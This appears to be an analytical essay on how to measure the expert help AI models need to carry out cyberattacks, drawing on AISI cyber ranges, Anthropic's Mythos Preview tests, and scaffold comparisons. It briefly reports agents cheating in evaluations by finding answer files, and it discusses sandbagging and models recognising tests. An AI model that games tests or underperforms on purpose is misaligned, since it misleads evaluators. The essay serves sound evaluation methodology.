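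Anthropic compared three attempts on the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 with standard tools searched the machine it started on, wrongly concluded that its environment was too restricted, and gave up before finding a target. Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo took data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools recognised the software on a web server, recalled a published flaw in it, wrote a working attack and reached the databases. Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack, but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out and did not recover when its first approach failed. Incalmo supplied that knowledge for Sonnet 3.5, but Sonnet 4.5 did not need this help.

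On this one network, the newer model needed less help. The older model succeeded only with expert software, while the newer one sometimes succeeded with tools that anyone can install. But two successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If the true rate is 40%, the minimum help needed has fallen for an evaluator who requires a 30% success rate, but not for one who requires 50%.

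Sonnet 4.5's two successes may also have been smaller than the older model's success with the toolkit. Anthropic's announcement says Sonnet 4.5 took all of the simulated personal data, but its side-by-side comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for the older model with the toolkit. The flaw dates from 2017 and is well documented, so Sonnet 4.5 may have remembered the attack. A fourth attempt, with Sonnet 4.5 using Incalmo, would have shown whether the newer model's best result had also improved.

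### The same short request to a stronger model

In April 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how they searched open-source software for zero-days.

1. They put the program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection.
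2. They asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. They started many copies of Mythos Preview in Claude Code and pointed each at a different file, taking the highest-rated files first. The request was one paragraph long and amounted to asking the model to find a security flaw.
4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and returned either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing.
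5. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

Carlini and colleagues say that finding nearly all of the flaws took no human intervention after the first request. The user had to give very little instruction, but the work took other kinds of effort. Specialists designed the search, and they concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm those with almost no mistakes. Professional reviewers then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. An attacker could skip most of that review, since running the attack would show whether it works.

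Searching the OpenBSD operating system for flaws took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total. The search turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A criminal group could afford the whole search more easily than a curious teenager could.

The most quoted comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Mozilla had since fixed them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. Both models started from known flaws, so the test measures how well they build exploits, not how well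 they find flaws. Both also had the same help, so the test doesn't show how much, if at all, an expert's help would have improved Opus 4.6's results.

A broader test that gave each model the same help had a similar result. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

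They also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model picked out 40 that looked usable, then built working exploits in more than half of its attempts. Anyone can compile such a list, which helps in estimating how many people could use the model this way. But the report gives no figure for an older model on the same list, so the test cannot show whether newer models need less help.

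Two attempts to exploit one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system come closer to a real comparison of effort. Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an exploit that gave complete control of the machine, after a request that didn't mention the flaw or its location. An outside company had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. This is a single case, and different teams made the two attempts, so we don't know how many tries either model would need on average.

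Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is relevant to whether people outside the field can use the model, but it is an anecdote, and the report does not say how many engineers tried or how often the model failed to produce an exploit. Engineers at a leading AI company are also far from typical beginners. They can read code and tell when a program has really crashed, and they had colleagues who had built tools for this job.

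Human skill still made a difference with the most capable models. In several browser attacks, Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview to turn its first result into something more serious. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it had not managed to exploit any of them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) drew on the experience of early users and suggested that results might depend more on how well people direct the models and check their output than on full autonomy.

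### Cyber ranges with only a goal

On its cyber ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model an objective and then leaves it to work alone. Every model gets the same minimal help, and AISI compares models by how far they get.

The range AISI used in spring 2026, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Both had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when the budget ran out.

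The number of steps a model completes gives a rough idea of what a user would have to add. If a model stops after 16 steps of a 32-step attack, the user might have to complete the other 16. But the model might have been stuck on one hard step and able to finish the rest alone if an expert had solved it. AISI's averages don't show whether a user would have to do half the attack or answer a single question. Restarting the model just past the point where it stopped would show which.

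At first, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that testers had used two versions of the model under the same name. It cites a later AISI result in which the version that partners received finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Comparisons of effort across models therefore need to account for which version each tester had.

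The cyber range "The Last Ones" was difficult for models only briefly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, and that the downloadable GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. A run with the full token budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Money is one kind of effort, and the amount needed for that level of progress fell by almost half, although the range still had no defenders.

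AISI then built "Zero Energy", the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. It had stronger security controls, and the designers deliberately left no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs, and a technical fault cut the twelfth short.

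*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which draws on the institute's technical paper, reports that the models received only the objective. They started on a computer with standard attack software and no login details for the company's network. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters for measuring effort because the builders of Incalmo had to write tools for a particular target themselves when they worked with 2025 models.

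Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate at 74% or more, with 95% confidence, so the result does not depend on setting the threshold at 50%. However, the test shows only that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same help. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol could have succeeded that way, the minimum help a model needs to attack this network has fallen. If Sol would have failed even with an expert's guidance, the Astra models can do something that no user could have got Sol to do.

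Comparing the two Astra models is more informative about effort, because both nearly always succeed. The median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, both drops of more than 60%. A price cut could explain the lower cost but not the shorter time. The best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but like the $50 run on OpenBSD, it is a poor guide to what a user should expect to pay.

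AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to alarms. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The mistake presumably helped all three models equally, so it does not explain why Sol failed. But it means the Astra models started with internal access as well as the goal. Someone attacking a real company would have to gain that access or buy it. AISI plans to test models with and without this initial access separately in the next version. It has not measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

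Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider set of targets, its FrontierCyber suite. Each challenge gives a model real software or hardware and a goal that the testers can verify, with no planted flaw or set route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
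| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

These scores also rose while the amount of help stayed the same. Irregular adds that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token, so Astra must have used fewer tokens. The cost of a successful run also fell with the two Astra models on Zero Energy. But the user also pays for failed runs, and Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges.

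Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very good. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite category seems to be an exception, since neither model solved any of its challenges. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy a hardened network, so "hardened" covers a wide range of difficulty.

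The row on avoiding detection may matter most for the claim about beginners. Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, and AISI's ranges have no staff an attacker would need to hide from. A user who gets an attack from a one-sentence prompt may still need an expert to keep the victim from noticing it.

### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, critics argued that much weaker models could find the flaws it had showcased. The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, told them where its input came from, and asked each to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per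 million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and one reported no flaw.

Fort concluded that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", meaning the expertise that people build into the software around it. Many readers took the experiment as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, and it does count against the idea that only Mythos Preview could recognise these flaws. But it also suggests that Mythos Preview needed less help than the small models. Somebody had to know which function to show them, whereas Mythos Preview started from a whole operating system and a one-paragraph request, so it did part of the expert's work itself. Model A and model B in the invented example differ in the same way.

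Fort said explicitly that he had not tested whether small models could find the flaws unaided. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, comes closer because it tried the same flaws at more than one level of help. Semgrep gave five models first the whole file and then only the faulty function, and ran each test eight times. For the FreeBSD flaw, the table shows the number of runs in which a model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of what was wrong.

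| Model | Whole file | Faulty function only |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 2 or 3 of 8 |

Semgrep's tables give different counts for DeepSeek. Gemini named the right function and the general kind of flaw in all eight runs with the function alone, but did not explain the mechanism. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs with the whole file, but identified at least two of the three parts of the mechanism every time it was given the function.

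With the extra help, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 went from failing most or all of the time to succeeding every time. This is the best direct evidence that the dispute is about effort. But a model that failed eight times out of eight could still have a true success rate as high as 37%, so a user willing to pay for many more runs might have found the flaw with an older model. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found each flaw, but not how often a copy would find it when pointed at the right file.

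Critics say AISLE gave the models more help than Fort describes. Semgrep says the models had a precise description of how each flaw worked, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the sceptics' arguments, makes a similar complaint about hints. If the critics are right, the small models needed even more help than Fort's account suggests, and the gap in effort between them and Mythos Preview was wider.

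Fort could reply that pointing a model at the right function takes no expertise, because a script can point it at every function in turn. For a program with 10,000 functions, at 2,000 tokens per function and $0.11 per million tokens, this would cost $2.20. But the user would then have to check what the model flagged. If it wrongly flags one sound function in ten, the user has about 1,000 false alarms and perhaps one real flaw. At 15 minutes each, a competent reviewer would need 250 hours to sort them out, and a beginner could not do it at all.

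The function count, token count and error rate in that example are invented, but AISLE's follow-up suggests that the problem is real. After a reader raised the question, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They correctly called it safe in only 6 of the 18 runs. Three models flagged both the repaired and the faulty code every time, so a user could not tell from their answers which version he had. Models should do better on ordinary code, since repaired code looks very much like the faulty original. Fort agrees that the surrounding system has to catch these errors, and AISLE puts its expertise into that system.

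AISLE's *System Over Model* then described a simple scaffold that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. It repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as those in the first experiment, and it found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is stronger evidence against Anthropic's account than the tests on isolated functions. AISLE also released the scaffold for free. If it filters false alarms well enough for a beginner to use the results, then minimum help for finding this kind of flaw had already fallen a long way before Mythos Preview, and what had been missing was free software. Fort claims in a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that the company's full system, using widely available models, matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the full system contains much expert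 work that a beginner would not have.

Mythos Preview's advantage in building exploits is less disputed. In AISLE's tests, Fort described the hardest practical obstacle in the FreeBSD exploit to the small models, but none of them found the method Mythos Preview had used to get past it. Several proposed other methods, which nobody tested. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered AISLE's work and a second replication, and noted that neither ruled out an advantage for Mythos Preview in building exploits.

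Epoch AI made much the same division in its June 2026 review of the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large gain in score, but each benchmark gives every model the same help, so the estimate doesn't measure how much expert guidance an older model would have needed to keep up.

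The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

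Even so, curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms there were. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Part of the reason is that the model can often build an exploit to check that a flaw is real. An expert using an older model could do that checking himself, so the improvement would save him some hours, but it would give a beginner who can't check flaws a result he could use.

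## Errors in measuring effort and how to catch them

Measured elicitation effort is too low when somebody other than the imagined user supplies part of the help, and too high when the tester overlooks help that the user could easily get. In many of these cases the success rate is accurate, but the record of who or what produced it is wrong.

### Help that nobody recorded

An expert can help a model before the first run by choosing the target or the kind of flaw to look for, as Anthropic's specialists did when they focused on memory errors. A beginner with the same short prompt would not have known what to choose.

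Experts also put knowledge into prompts that look simple. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests for AI agents that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran in March 2025. One contestant spent 17 hours on his agent and reworked its prompts several times. He told the model not to guess the answer, to inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and to prefer certain tools that it handled well. Anyone could type those instructions, but he found out that the model needed them by watching it fail.

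An evaluator can check whether a prompt contains expertise by asking people from the stated population to write their own prompts from a description of the goal. If the success rate drops, the original prompt contained expertise. The evaluator can also choose targets at random from a list fixed in advance.

The test environment can also give a model unintended help. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 33 Cybench puzzles, whose software came with a file listing the answers. Before starting, they made that file unreadable and deleted other copies of the answers, because an agent that found one would have got full credit without hacking anything. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so leaks are probably not rare. The mistake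 in its Zero Energy network also gave the models unrecorded help, in the form of internal access. The usual sign is a correct answer with no work leading up to it, which someone can notice only by reading the record of the run. AISI has released software to help with this.

Memory is harder to rule out. Sonnet 4.5 recalled a published flaw when it attacked the copy of the Equifax network, and players often publish solutions to old competition puzzles like those in Cybench. The result is still valid for published flaws (N-days), because a criminal who attacks unpatched machines benefits from the model's memory just as the tester did. It is an error, though, to treat the result as evidence about flaws that nobody has described yet. Evaluators can compare success on flaws published before and after the end of the model's training data, or change the details of a known flaw and see whether the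 model still succeeds. New puzzles in a live contest also help, since their solutions are unlikely to be in the training data.

### Money in place of skill

A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 12 attempts 46% of the time, and at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI used 12 attempts and Anthropic used 30, so the same model would have looked far better in Anthropic's tests. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once", but its average success rate on the challenges about avoiding detection was only 52%. A headline result that counts a task as solved after any success should also include the single-attempt success rate.

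Money can also replace skill at prompting. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an agent built on a modest downloadable model, without outside knowledge or a stronger model. They used eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost under $36. On 36 puzzles from a contest for high-school students, the agent started with a 58% success rate in one attempt. In the best method, the model read its own failed attempt and rewrote the prompt before trying again, which improved on that rate by more than 40%. On a help scale, rewriting a failed prompt would normally count as the user's work.

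Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because the starting figure counts one attempt and the improved figure counts any success among several. The method also requires a target that resets after each failure. Wei and colleagues contrast such targets with a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. An attacker facing a target that locks has to improve the agent elsewhere and then get the attack right the first time, so evaluators should report results for the two kinds of target separately.

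Too small a token budget makes a model seem to need more elicitation effort than it does. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on each cyber task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about 2 hours. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. No model finished "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million might have wrongly concluded that the models needed an expert's guidance rather than a larger budget.

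The token budget also affects comparisons between models. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and AISI's estimate of the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI recommends reporting success as a curve against budget and checking whether the curve has stopped rising.

Two models can have equal token budgets but very different dollar budgets. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tasks that both models always solved cost an average of $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could buy about 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, a difference that would be missed if the models were compared at five attempts each.

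### Safeguards that differ between test and product

Many of the strongest results come from models with their safeguards off, so it is misleading to quote them as evidence of what a member of the public can do. This error is easy to spot when a report's methods section describes a model that never refuses but its conclusion is about ordinary users.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by separately reporting the minimum help the model needs with safeguards off and the extra work needed to get past the released product's safeguards. The two figures should not be added together, because the tasks may require different skills, and once one person gets past the safeguards, many others may be able to use the same method until the developer responds.

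Whether effort is measured with safeguards on or off matters much less for downloadable models. Their developers cannot monitor or ban people who run them privately, and AISI says users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of these models. The effort measured with safeguards off is therefore close to what a member of the public would need.

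### Scaffolds built into products

In Palisade's first contest, CAI, an agent its makers had spent about 500 hours developing, solved 19 of 20 puzzles. Palisade entered Claude Code unmodified, with a prompt telling it to solve hacking puzzles, and it also solved 19. Anthropic's engineers had already done much of the work that CAI's makers did themselves. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such products, counts 43 tools in Claude Code.

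Users do need less effort with the new product, but it is an error to attribute the drop to the model. An older model may also need less help inside the new product, and a vendor can change the product without changing the model. To separate the effects of the model and the product, an evaluator has to test both models in both scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such results from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real software.

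| Model | mini-SWE-agent (plain scaffold) | OpenHands (fuller scaffold) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

Testing the older model in the plain scaffold and the newer one in OpenHands would have shown a rise of 17.6 points. Changing the model alone raises the score by 12.1 points in the plain scaffold but only 4.0 in OpenHands. The older model in OpenHands scores higher than the newer model in the plain scaffold.

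A product name is a poor record of which scaffold a test used. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex scaffold grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million between April and July 2026. An evaluator who runs "Codex" in spring and again in summer is using two different versions of the scaffold, so evaluators should report the exact version. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for small models, cites a proposal to make scaffold disclosure mandatory.

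Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide the closest look at how much the scaffold matters in hacking. They changed only the scaffold around one mid-strength model, alias2-mini.

| Scaffold | Puzzles solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |

The choice of scaffold more than doubled the number of solved puzzles, and the two best scaffolds got the same result at very different costs. Each scaffold ran only once per puzzle, and some counts in the paper's text differ from those in its results table. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and the model. Their own scaffold came last, so they don't seem to have favoured it, though the paper does promote a system that combines several scaffolds. That system solved 19 puzzles, while four scaffolds running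 side by side without sharing notes solved 17. When the researchers reran those four, they solved one puzzle they had missed before and missed one they had solved, so a difference of two puzzles is weak evidence that the combined system is better.

CAI came last in the 2026 comparison, but in Palisade's second contest, a year earlier, it solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Claude Code solved only 5. Palisade had not set up Claude Code to connect to outside machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required. In the 2026 comparison, CAI was limited to 100 turns, which may have held it back. Such configuration details can reverse a ranking of scaffolds. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a survey of 66 combinations of model and scaffold found that the ranking of models can change too. It is safer to test each model in at least two scaffolds and report both results.

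### Scaffolds that anyone can download

In the invented example, model A yields just 33.4 expected successes, against 388.6 for model B, because only ten of the 900 people can supply the expert scaffold (L3) it needs. Now suppose one of the ten publishes the scaffold, and all 900 people get it and can run it. The two people with live expertise still succeed 80% of the time, and the other 898 succeed 60% of the time:

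898 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.80 = 540.4

Model A with the free scaffold is now more dangerous than model B without it. If everyone used the scaffold with model B too, the total would be 898 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.90 = 765.1. Model B would still be ahead, but by a factor of 1.4, down from almost 12.

The comparison between models A and B depends heavily on the condition that everyone can run the scaffold. If only some of the 890 people below L3 can run it, in the same proportion at each level, model A's total passes model B's 388.6 once that proportion reaches about 70%. Installing software, paying for the model and fixing a broken set-up all count as effort, so using a published scaffold may still take L1 effort rather than none.

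Misuse risk depends on the effort left to the next user, not the effort the first user put in. A test can correctly record 500 hours of expert work and still overstate how hard the model is to use a week later, if someone has published a scaffold by then. Evaluators should look for published scaffolds before setting the help levels, have someone from the stated population install them, and repeat the check when a good new one appears. Such a search would include, for example, Incalmo and AISLE's free scanner.

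A person may not have to build or find a scaffold if a model can write one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which received no further training. The tasks were questions about what characters in a situation know, believe or want. Each builder model saw 195 sample questions with answers and tested its scaffold on them about five times on average before the final test on the full set of 3,900.

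GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a scaffold and averaged 0.763 across 57 runs with model-written scaffolds, a gain of 0.275. Every run beat the score without a scaffold. The best reached 0.912, close to the 0.939 of a human-designed scaffold and well above the 0.619 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without one. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, it gained 0.193 on average.

These were not hacking tasks, and some of the gain came from ordinary code that replaced the model's reasoning. One of the four question sets had rules regular enough for a program to answer almost every question. A company network would rarely be that regular. The gain also depended on the model being helped. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 0.761, gained 0.110.

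There is also some evidence from hacking. Wei and colleagues had a model redesign its own agent's workflow and found versions that scored better on new puzzles, although the results varied a lot between redesigns. GCAI, which tied for third place in the 33-puzzle comparison, is a 1,344-line scaffold that a language model rewrote repeatedly, keeping only changes that improved its score. If such methods become reliable, a user with only a bare goal will be able to get an expert scaffold for the cost of having a model write it. The minimum help that older models need would then fall without any change to the models themselves.

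### Whether a better scaffold keeps helping

Barbaste and colleagues suggest that, for a given model and set of tasks, success rises steeply with the first few parts of a scaffold and then flattens. They call this a "guiding intuition" and did not test it. One of their reasons is that mini-SWE-agent, with about 100 lines of code, has a reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, in the same range as far larger products. If they are right, a beginner with a plain scaffold can already get results close to those of an expert toolmaker.

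Results on bug repair fit the related claim that stronger models gain less from a good scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range mixes two models, so the scaffold's effect is uncertain, but it is probably smaller than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

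On more open-ended work the pattern can reverse, with better models gaining more from a fuller scaffold. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, the fuller scaffold, across ten models. For the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage in bug repair shrank from 6 points to 2.7 as the models improved. When the task was to rebuild a whole program from scratch, only the newest models made consistent use of OpenCode. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* describes a similar result from a study by Starace, who had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold but found that the most capable model gained the most on the harder tasks.

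Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, which would reduce the need for a scaffold on that task but not on others. Breaking into an unfamiliar network seems more open-ended, since nobody supplies the sequence of steps. The shrinking benefit of scaffolds on bug repair is therefore poor evidence that expert scaffolds no longer matter for long attacks.

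### Testers who try too little and models that hold back

Even if the curve flattens eventually, past tests have stopped well before that point. Petrov and Volkov give two examples. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory flaw, which Google's Project Zero raised to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On another hacking benchmark, researchers took GPT-4o from 40% to 92% in five weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions reports that outsiders using scaffolds found more cyber ability than developers' pre-release tests had shown.

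Testers can check for this error by seeing whether scores were still rising when they stopped, or by letting other people try. Palisade did the latter, offering $7,500 in prizes. It set the difficulty of its first contest so that one of its own agents would solve about half of the puzzles. That agent solved 14 of 20, but four others solved 19, including the one that took its maker 17 hours. Contests also produce data on effort if the organisers ask entrants about their hours, spending and experience. The results depend on who enters, though. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for attacking systems, and none accepted.

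A model may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. It could then appear to need expert help with a task it can do when given only the goal. To hold back only during tests, it would have to recognise them, which may not be difficult. When the AI Security Institute put an agent in a sealed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. Suspicious signs include failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or scoring much worse when the prompt mentions a test. The institute has compared ten detection methods in an exercise where evaluators looked for sandbagging models. A little further training on correct solutions may also help. If a few examples raise the model's score sharply, it probably had the ability already.

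### What ten runs can and cannot show

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only ten times. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate that works reasonably well with small samples, is about 11% to 60%. For 2 successes in 10, it is about 6% to 51%. Evaluators cannot rank two models from these results. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their scores would still differ about four times in five.

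Larger gaps can be misleading too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's tests, says that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier version in 3. If the two versions were equally good, chance would divide the nine successes at least that unevenly 37% of the time, so the doubled success rate is weak evidence that the newer version is better.

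An evaluator needs about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% takes about 290 runs of each, which would cost almost $25,000 per model at the $85 a run that AISI paid for Opus 4.6. Few evaluators will do that many runs for one range, but those who don't can still report the interval and refrain from ranking the models.

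Charts that show the range of a model's results can mislead when some models had more runs than others. The AI Security Institute shaded the area between each model's best and worst run on "The Last Ones", with ten full-length runs for some models and five for others. The gap between best and worst can't shrink as runs are added, so a narrow band may just mean that the model had fewer runs.

Small samples can also put minimum help at the wrong level. Model B's true success rate from the bare goal is 35%, but in a test with ten runs at each level, it would still succeed in at least five of the ten bare-goal runs about 25% of the time. The evaluator would then report a reach of 900 instead of 400. Model B could also miss the 50% threshold at L1. With both errors possible, the evaluator would get the right answer in only about 47% of such tests.

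Running the same tasks under both conditions provides more information from a small sample. In the 33-puzzle comparison, Claude Code solved nine puzzles that CAI missed and missed one that CAI solved. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a difference, and more convincing than the totals of 15 and 7 alone. AISI has also released optstop, a program that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise.

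More runs on one task cannot show how a model does on other tasks. A hundred runs on a single range would give an excellent estimate of how the model does there, but almost no information about how it would do on another company's network. When the AI Security Institute estimates the length of task a model can handle, it resamples both tasks and runs, so its margin of error reflects the choice of tasks as well as chance variation between runs of the same task.

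### Why saturated tests hide the value of expertise

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, first with novices' prompts and then with experts' prompts, and measures the gap between the two scores. Tasks that the model solves with both sets of prompts add nothing to the gap. If there are 90 of these, the gap can't exceed 10 points, even if the model solves all the rest with the experts' prompts. A newer model that solves more of the tasks with both sets will show a smaller gap. The evaluator may conclude that expertise no longer matters, when the test just has too few tasks left on which expertise could make a difference. Tasks that the model fails with both sets of prompts also shrink the gap.

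Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-strength model partly for this reason. They expected a leading model to solve the easier puzzles in any scaffold, which would shrink the differences between scaffolds. AISI has had the same problem with its short cyber tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, so the upper end of AISI's estimates is very uncertain.

Evaluators can detect saturation by counting the tasks on which the two sets of prompts could still differ, and they should report that number beside the gap. Expressing the gap in odds (successes divided by failures) instead of percentage points also helps a little. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19. At 100% the odds have no finite value, and the only remedy is harder tasks. In Palisade's first contest, 500 hours of development seemed to bring at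 most a slightly faster finish. The advantage appeared only in the second contest, where the best agent solved less than a third of the puzzles.

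## Checking the measure against trials with human novices

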